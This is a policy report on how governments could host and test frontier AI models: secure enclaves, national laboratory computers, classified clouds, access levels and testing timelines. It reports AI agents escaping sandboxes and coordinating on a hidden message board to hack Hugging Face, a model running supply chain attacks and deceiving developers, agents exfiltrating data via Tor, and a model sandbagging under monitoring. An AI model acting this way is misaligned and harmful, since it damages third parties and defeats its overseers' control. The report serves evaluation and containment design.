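These rules need some changes for a testbed. The scanners in the SL5 draft look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A team that tests safeguards has to bring in hundreds of jailbreaks, so it would need an exemption for test material and a way to keep that material from any AI tools that help guard the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also say that no available scanner reliably catches content from a sophisticated attacker. Outgoing files need their own check, since the transcript of a test about weapons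 may reveal as much as the question.

**Physical protection.** The draft takes most of its building rules from the US standards for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and visitors pass through two sets of interlocking doors. Wireless devices are forbidden, and so are windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, from which an eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data. When secret material is outside its containers, guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

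Builders can't add most of this at short notice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from February 2026, found that, except for classified work, current data centre standards rarely require enough protection against stray signals. An agency that needs an enclave soon would do better to start with an accredited building than an ordinary data centre. Options include commercial data centres built for Secret and Top Secret work and the national laboratories.

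Testers already keep transcripts of what each agent does, but operators also need logs of who used the system and what they moved in or out. These logs must be stored where neither the agent nor a dishonest employee can alter them. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary offices may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. Someone still has to read the logs, though monitoring should be easier on a testbed because it has far fewer users than a public chatbot.

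### The agents that got out in July 2026

OpenAI had a failure of this kind during its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the site where CAISI got the weights for GLM-5.2. An unreleased research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of this activity.

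OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine what happened between 7 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the groups' analysis focuses on a secret message board that the agents used to work together. OpenAI first disclosed the board on 5 August, in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

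This is relevant to government testers because the models were running with reduced safeguards, which is how testers want to run them. A public model might refuse to attack a stranger's server, but testers who have asked the developer to remove such refusals can't rely on them if the sandbox is weak. The most informative tests therefore also need the strongest containment.

The incident suggests three rules for designing an enclave. The single-use machines that US agencies recommend for agents should have no shared storage or service where one agent can leave messages for another. If a test needs public software packages, staff should copy them into the enclave beforehand so that the agent doesn't need internet access. Staff should also keep the answer key and the scoring software on a different machine from the agent.

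A testbed also needs someone on duty to respond to alarms, who can stop a run without asking permission even when the deadline is close and stopping wastes expensive computer time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had appeared more than two months before the breach, and OpenAI concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security.

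An air gap would have protected Hugging Face but not OpenAI's internal systems. Other systems in a government enclave might hold weapons questions or another agency's files, and an agent that escapes from its sandbox could read or damage them without reaching the internet.

An enclave could meet every SL5 requirement for protecting weights and still be a poor place to run a skilled cyber agent. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft has no measures specific to such models. For tests of skilled cyber agents, it makes sense to also separate the sandboxes from the rest of the outer network, and to let only text pass between the model and its sandbox.

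### What the national laboratories had

Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, was the closest thing to a ready-made enclave. After it opened in April 2024, scientists used it for unclassified research for about a year, although the plan had "always been to move it to the secure network", according to *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). In January 2025 the laboratory announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on the machine. By 28 August, the models were running on Venado's NVIDIA chips on a classified network, according to NNSA (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identifies the model as o3.

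By the summer of 2025 a leading American developer had allowed its closed model to run on a government computer approved for classified work, so the legal and technical obstacles can evidently be overcome. But the launch came about seven months after the announcement, and o3 had been on public sale since April. Some of those seven months went into moving the whole computer to a new network, which the laboratory won't have to do again. Even so, testers who get 30 days with an unreleased model can't spend months installing it. They need an enclave that is already running and a practised way to load each new model.

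Researchers at the NNSA laboratories share Venado, and ExecutiveGov lists the aging of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats among the subjects they study. Of these two, only the guardrail work is close to what a testbed does, and weapons scientists have a strong claim on a computer that NNSA runs for them. CAISI would have to negotiate for time on Venado, and under S. 3952 NIST would normally have to pay for it.

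Sharing the machine also complicates security. A model that answers written questions about weapons can reasonably run near classified weapons data, since its testers need some of that data. But a cyber agent with its safeguards off should run far from that data, and after July 2026 the managers of a weapons laboratory would have good reason to refuse to host one.

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is much larger. It was the fastest supercomputer in the world when it entered the international rankings in November 2024. NNSA bought it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, which the United States no longer tests with explosions, so those simulations take priority. Its thousands of accelerators can hold many copies of a trillion-parameter model, but they are AMD chips, which use different system software from NVIDIA's. Engineers would have to adapt a model set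 up for NVIDIA hardware and then check that it still performed properly.

Supercomputers need other adjustments. Guo and Tomlinson explain that scientific machines run large simulations with very precise numbers, whereas AI data centres use less precise ones and handle a constant stream of requests. Scientists usually submit a job and wait their turn. An agent test, however, sends the model hundreds of short messages, and the test stalls if the model's chips go to another job halfway through, so the operators would have to reserve part of the machine for the length of the test.

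The AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is for testing hardware rather than AI models. Researchers can use its collection of unusual AI accelerators, from companies such as Cerebras and SambaNova, to find out how well the chips handle scientific work. A frontier testbed could use the Argonne staff's extensive knowledge of running models on unfamiliar chips, but the facility serves open science and has no secure enclave for a developer's secret weights.

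In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The department's planned computers include Solstice, an Argonne system with 100,000 NVIDIA chips for scientific research, and Mission, a Los Alamos system for classified weapons work. Both are intended for other work, so testers would still have to compete for time on them. They may do better to ask for a few servers of their own in an accredited laboratory building. A handful would be enough to run the trillion-parameter model in the example above without interrupting weapons simulations.

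## Commercial classified clouds

A testbed can also rent its computers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all run data centres for classified government work, and officials already use frontier models in some of them. A classified cloud region (a group of linked data centres) offers much the same services as a public one, but only government agencies and approved contractors can use it.

### How the companies run them

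Amazon Web Services (AWS) says it opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017. It later opened a second Top Secret region, more than 1,000 miles from the first, according to the news report *AWS launches its second Top Secret region*. In October 2025, AWS (2025) announced a second Secret region, in the western United States.

AWS says its Top Secret regions have "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens. Users connect over the government's classified networks. The isolation makes theft harder, but it also stops engineers from copying a new model or a software fix directly from the public cloud. They have to bring each file in and check it, as staff do in a secure enclave.

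Microsoft runs separate Secret and Top Secret versions of its Azure cloud. Oracle has ten regions for the US government and its customers, as Edwards reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026). Some of these regions handle Top Secret work and special access programmes, which have tighter limits on who may know about them. Google sells a disconnected version of its cloud that customers can install in their own buildings, which received Secret and Top Secret authorisation in 2024.

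The companies need approval from two parts of the government. The Defense Department sorts cloud services into impact levels by how sensitive the data is. Level 2 is for information the public may see, levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 is for Secret information. The department now also refers to a level 7, apparently for networks above Secret. Its Defense Information Systems Agency examines a company's cloud and grants a provisional authorisation. AWS has one at level 6 for its Secret regions.

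The intelligence agencies follow their own rule, Intelligence Community Directive 503. Under it, an agency picks security measures from a NIST catalogue, assessors check that the measures work, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. AWS went through this process for its second Top Secret region.

These approvals cover the cloud but not what a customer does inside it. According to AWS, each Defense customer must write its own security plan, which its officials review alongside the provider's documents. A testbed could rely on Amazon's documents for the fences, guards and network isolation. It would still have to show how it stops a cyber agent from escaping its sandbox, which most reviewers have never had to judge. Tests that use nuclear weapons data would also have to meet separate rules for that data.

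The early Top Secret work came under a $600 million contract with the intelligence agencies, according to Silicon UK's *AWS 'Secret Region' Serves US Government Customers* (2017). The Defense Department later asked all four companies to bid for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. In December 2022 it gave each of them a share, with a combined ceiling of $9 billion.

A testbed doesn't have to belong to either group of agencies. AWS opened its Secret region to other government customers from the start. MeriTalk reports that a newer scheme lets defence contractors and research institutions use the same Secret regions as the military. An outside testing organisation with the right clearances could therefore work there too.

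### When frontier models arrived

In May 2024 Microsoft disclosed that it had installed GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. OpenAI had released the model to the public 14 months earlier. Microsoft (2025) announced in January that its Azure OpenAI Service was authorised for Top Secret work. According to FedScoop, this gave agencies access to GPT-4o, which had been public for eight months. Microsoft (2025) reported in April that the service had received authorisation at impact level 6 in early February.

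The wait then became much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Microsoft's *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* reports that the model is available in both the Secret and Top Secret clouds. C# Corner's *Microsoft Advances AI Capabilities in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) dates Microsoft's expansion of AI in those clouds to January, so the delay was probably only weeks. One likely reason is that Microsoft already had approval for the service and only had to add a model to it.

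Anthropic made a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Defense Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives these dates, in a lawsuit between the company and the department. Claude Gov has no public release to compare with, so the same kind of delay can't be calculated.

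On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements to put AI on its level 6 and 7 networks. Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection, and Edwards adds Oracle. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September the military had moved most of its classified work from Claude to other companies' models, including newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

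Even a few weeks' delay is too long for a testbed, because the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 comes before the developer's other trusted partners get the model. Microsoft's fastest known installation came after the public release, so the host would have to load a model at least a couple of months earlier than it has so far.

### Hosting a model for use and for testing

The same data centre can serve officials who want a model's help with a task and testers who want to find out what the model can do no matter who uses it, but it has to be set up differently for each.

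| | For officials to use | For testing |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A finished model, sometimes adapted for government | The model the developer is about to release, unchanged during the test |
| Safeguards | Loose enough for authorised work | One version with safeguards off, another with all of them on |
| Access to internals | None needed | Needed for fine-tuning and some other tests |
| Logs | Enough to spot misuse and security breaches | Complete transcripts of every run |
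| Who may see results | The user and the user's agency | Testers, decision-makers and some of the developer's cleared staff |
| Accelerators | A steady supply for many users | A large supply for a few weeks |

The best public description of a model on classified networks comes from the lawsuit over Claude, and much of it is based on a declaration by an Anthropic executive. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but the government did not rebut the declaration and relied on part of it.

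Some of what the court describes would suit testers well. A deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic can't change it or shut it down, and can update it only by supplying a new model to replace it. Testers can therefore repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which they can't be sure of when the developer runs the model. Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts, so it wouldn't learn secret test questions.

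Other features of Claude Gov would make evaluation harder. It differs from the model that Anthropic sells to the public, so a test of one may give misleading results about the other. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered this difference in 2025, when the commercial model refused some of its prompts. Claude Gov also records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, so an evaluator testing whether Anthropic's public filters would stop an attacker needs those filters in the enclave too.

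Because Anthropic lacks access, its engineers also can't see the transcript when a test goes wrong, and they would need clearances to come in and help. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a new developer couldn't get one in time for a 30-day test.

Testers also need a programming interface to the model, not just a chat window, because agent software can't run without one. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform, has no such interface and that he or she can't build agents on it. GenAI.mil is unclassified, and classified platforms may differ, but the complaint shows that a platform can work for staff and still be nearly useless for testing.

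Before the government uses a new Claude model, the cloud providers and the Defense Department each test its security and performance. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its responses with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this work. Because a model that performs well on an analyst's tasks may also perform well on a terrorist's, the existing staff and procedures need to be adapted.

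### The case for renting

The argument that a testbed can rent this capacity has four premises:

1. The classified regions have approval to hold secret questions and answers.
2. Developers already let their models run there, and engineers know how to install them.
3. A host can set aside part of a region, with enough accelerators, for testers.
4. The government can keep each model there for as long as the test takes.

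If all four hold, renting should be much quicker than building an enclave and would spare NIST the job of running one.

The cloud regions are already approved, but the testbed still needs approval for its own security plan and must meet the extra rules for nuclear data. It is encouraging that models have already been installed in these regions, though most were finished versions. An unreleased version with its safeguards off is more valuable to a thief and more dangerous to run, so a developer that agrees to host a finished model there may not agree to host an unreleased one.

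A developer may also worry about putting its next model on a rival's machines. Google makes Gemini and owns part of Anthropic, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Oracle rents computers to OpenAI. The government worries that a technician at the host who saw the test questions could pass them to colleagues who train models. The next model would then score well without being any safer, or would refuse exactly the questions on the test.

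Security clearances and criminal penalties make such leaks less likely. Officials could also test each model with a host that already serves it to the public, since that company already handles the weights. But the host is often also an investor in the developer. If Amazon hosts Claude for a test, a company with money in Anthropic takes part in evaluating Anthropic's model. This may be acceptable for a security check, but a testbed should have its own staff run the tests and grade the answers. They should also compare the scores from the host's installation with the developer's own, as CAISI did for its copy of GLM-5.2.

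Capacity is harder to judge from outside. Most servers in a cloud have no AI accelerators, so AWS's claim that customers can start "hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes" doesn't show how many accelerators are available. An isolated region also can't borrow machines from the public cloud when it runs short. The May 2026 agreements will add users to the same networks, and in a war or an intelligence emergency the military's own work would take priority.

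A testbed could avoid the queue by reserving servers all year. The servers would sit idle between tests unless the staff used them to rerun old tests or to test models with public weights. Contracts for classified computing already exist, but somebody has to adapt them to include a reservation for testing and find the money for it.

### The dispute that removed Claude

The government lost much of its use of Anthropic's models in 2026. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department had asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The department argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to limit lawful military operations. Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI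 makes possible.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of contracts for national security systems. A memorandum of 5 March gave the Defense Department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks.

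The order soon affected agencies that a testbed would depend on. NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, and several offices of the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent, removed the company's products. On 26 March the California court suspended these measures. That July, CAISI was able to test Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 through cloud services. According to news reports cited by the court, the NSA was using Mythos in the spring, even though it is part of the department that was removing Claude.

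The courts have since disagreed, under different laws. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the department's separate exclusion of the company. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

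Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude Gov and could supply updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The California judge had pointed out that the department tests every new version and never explained why that wouldn't catch a tampered one. Testing reduces this risk but can't rule it out, because a hidden fault in any developer's model may appear only in response to a prompt that nobody tried. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

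The appeals court's decision lets the Defense Department keep removing Claude but does not bar the rest of the government from using it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

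For now, a testbed that rents cloud capacity through the Energy or Commerce departments could host Claude, while one on a Defense network might need an exception to do so. That is awkward for the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department and decides under Executive Order 14409 which models the voluntary framework covers.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wanted several. Having several models helps officials who use AI, because another model can often do the same job, but testers learn very little about Claude by testing Grok. The fourth premise therefore needs the most adapting. A testbed would need an agreement with each developer that is separate from any purchase of the model. The agreement would let testers keep a fixed copy until they finish, even if the two sides have a dispute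 over something else.

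## What developers hand over to government testers

A developer that promises testers "access" to a model may mean an ordinary customer account, a file of weights or a desk in the company's offices. Deeper access lets testers answer more questions, but it exposes more of the developer's secrets and usually takes more equipment and staff. The table starts with the shallowest form.

| Form of access | What testers can find out | What it exposes | What each side must supply |
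|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | What a customer can do with the model, and how well its safeguards hold | The test questions, to the developer | Testers need an account |
| Interface to an unreleased model | The same, while there is still time to fix problems | The questions, and the developer's next product | The developer runs a fixed version; testers have their agent software ready |
| Safeguards-off model | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | A dangerous tool, to anyone who breaks into the testers' systems | The developer sets up separate access; testers contain and monitor the model |
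| Full reasoning and internal activity | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it is holding back | Training methods that rivals could copy | The developer records the data; testers need specialists to read it |
| Permission to retrain | What a thief could turn the model into | Part of the developer's training system | Either side provides chips for training |
| Weights | Nearly all of the above, as often as testers like, with secret questions | The company's most valuable file | Testers need a secure enclave |
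| Evaluators inside the company | How the company trained the model, and whether it follows its own rules | Potentially almost everything | The company gives staff time and supervision; the evaluators' employer gives up people for months |

### Early access and CAISI's agreements

Early access can help testers even when they later attack the finished product. CAISI had access to ChatGPT Agent before its 2025 release, which helped the team understand how OpenAI had built it. The team later found two flaws in the released system that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. OpenAI reports that the testers got past those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent.

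According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all of the major American frontier developers, though Meta is not among them.

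The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. They also allow classified testing and let evaluators from other agencies take part. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models not yet available to the public. But developers don't always supply a version with safeguards off, so testers can't rely on having the same depth of access to every model.

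### What UK AISI found with the classifiers off

UK AISI can switch off developers' classifiers, the outer filters that block dangerous requests or actions, because it is a trusted testing partner. It did so when testing GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. Staff gave the model a simulated security test and checked whether it attacked software outside the test's scope.

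According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs ended in a completed supply chain attack. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people install. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

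OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so testers with a customer account might have seen little of it. But the percentages compare three models, not one model with and without its classifiers, so they don't show how many attacks the classifiers would have stopped. Some of the increase may also come from skill, since a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail. UK AISI's main reservation is that the models may have detected that they were in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

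OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, is more reassuring. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These results are consistent with the supply chain attacks, because a model may behave well in everyday programming and badly in a security exercise. Officials who had only the developer's report would not have known about the attacks.

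This access also puts a burden on the testers. In July 2026, UK AISI was running cyber tests with classifiers off and open internet access, to match what a capable attacker would have. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI said agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and it later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply chain attack.

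### Chinese models, which need no agreement

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities on 23 July. The testers didn't need a version with the safeguards turned off, because the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, and the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of their tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. The testers could choose their own set-up for GLM-5.2 because CAISI had downloaded its weights.

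In the benchmark, models build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes had disabled the outer filters on the closed American models to reduce refusals. With the filters on, those models would probably have scored lower, making Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

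Officials can also use tests of closed models to anticipate what open models will be able to do. UK AISI found in July that the open Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, testing a closed model without safeguards today gives officials some idea of what anyone will be able to download next year. UK AISI cautions that the result doesn't show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

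The government's framework for early access has little effect on Chinese developers. It depends on companies wanting to stay in the US government's "good graces", a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and it places no restrictions on open models after their release. CAISI can test open models thoroughly once the weights are public, but by then nobody can recall them.

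### Reasoning, internal activity and retraining

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary, partly because rivals could train their own models on the full text. The full text can change how testers interpret a result. In UK AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Without the reasoning, testers would have seen only that Astra asked first and appeared to think it had permission.

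Written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on an evaluation, without being caught. This is a serious problem for a testbed because a low score could come from a model that is hiding its ability. The evidence comes largely from tests with such instructions, so it doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

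Testers can study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply, for patterns that accompany deception or deliberate failure. An ordinary interface doesn't return these numbers, so the developer must either run the testers' analysis software alongside the model or give the testers the weights. Testers also need specialists who can interpret the results, and the methods are still experimental.

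Retraining a model reveals risks that testers can't find by asking it questions. Some developers try to make a model safe by removing dangerous material from its training data. UK AISI studied this approach in open protein models and reported in October 2026 that it worked but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Testers who only query such a model might therefore miss a dangerous ability that someone with the weights could restore with some further training. The institute didn't need anyone's permission because the protein models were open. To retrain a closed model, testers need either a way to submit training data to the developer's system or the weights and enough chips to train them.

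### What fits into 30 days

The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Suppose that a developer gives the full 30 days and offers both a safeguards-off version and the version it plans to release. A well-prepared team might divide the time like this:

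| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Connect to the model and reproduce some of the developer's own scores |
| 5–11 | Try a small set of tasks, read the results by hand, repair prompts and tools |
| 12–18 | Run the full set of tests on the safeguards-off version |
| 19–23 | Have specialists grade the answers and read the transcripts |
| 24–27 | Repeat faulty runs and test the version with safeguards on |
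| 28–30 | Brief the developer and officials |

Long agent tests are hard to fit into this schedule. UK AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve such runs would take about 21 days back to back, so testers need many copies of the range and enough computing capacity to run them at once. If they later find a fault in the range, each repeat takes most of two days. Cost is less of a problem, since a typical Astra run cost $429. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

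Testers can't build a substantial new test in thirty days. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If testers find in the second week that a model can beat their hardest range, they can report that it has at least the ability the range requires, but they can't measure how much more it has.

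The window is also too short for some other work. A larger computing budget can raise an agent's score, but it often means longer runs. A developer can fix a software flaw within days, but if testers find that the model itself needs retraining, they are unlikely to see the result before the window closes. Studies with human volunteers or laboratory work usually take months. A 90-day window would have allowed another round of testing and some retraining experiments, but not a new range like Zero Energy.

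The government can gain time by starting earlier. CAISI's agreements let it study a model's predecessors and keep studying models after release, so it can have most of its tests and tools ready in advance. If the developer asks early enough, the NSA can also decide whether a model is covered without using any of the 30 days.

How officials apply the rule is partly secret. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. That could affect UK AISI, which tests American models before release and has often worked jointly with CAISI.

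Officials were influencing releases before they had finalised the framework. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* counts two models whose release terms the government shaped within weeks of the order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If that is right, testers can expect to get models, but pressure on developers to delay a release does not lengthen a test.

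### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Normally either the evaluators trust the developer with their questions or the developer trusts the evaluators with its weights. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the processor, could remove that choice. In outline, a test works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluators each approve the code that will run.
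2. The developer supplies the encrypted model, and the evaluators supply their encrypted questions.
3. The hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running, and each side unlocks its data only if the record matches the approved code.
4. The model answers the questions inside the protected area, and only the evaluators receive the responses.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement on such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit software developer. The agreement is a CRADA, a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. CAISI's *Announcement* (2026) says the partners want to make rigorous tests possible when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. They will use OpenMined's PySyft, which manages how each side submits material, approves code and runs it.

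*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot in which OpenMined tried the idea with Anthropic and UK AISI. The pilot used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, so neither side risked exposing real secrets. In August 2026, Google DeepMind went further and let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses.

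*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggests that the method will be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and government bodies. The pilot was quite different from either use. It tested Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, on sets of prompts, whereas testing a cyber agent requires tools and a network for it to attack. The pilot also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that the hardware protections would work even against Google.

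Testing out of the developer's sight also creates a safety risk. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has monitored all use of Astra-based models with tools inside the company and alerted staff who can stop a run. It can't do this if it can't see what a government agent is doing. The testbed would then need its own monitoring, which may be harder if the developer won't let testers see the model's full reasoning.

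### Evaluators inside the company

Testers who have a model's weights still can't see how the company trained the model or responded to warning signs. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent "embedded evaluators" with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. On 29 September executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

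The companies and evaluators then had to settle who would control the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it only redacts confidential information.

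Anthropic first chose Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should do this job. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given employee-level access to six researchers from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

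On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity. The Apollo and Transluce projects would take longer than the government's 30-day window.

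The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong, since OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

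Evaluators also depend on employees feeling free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three staff members in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

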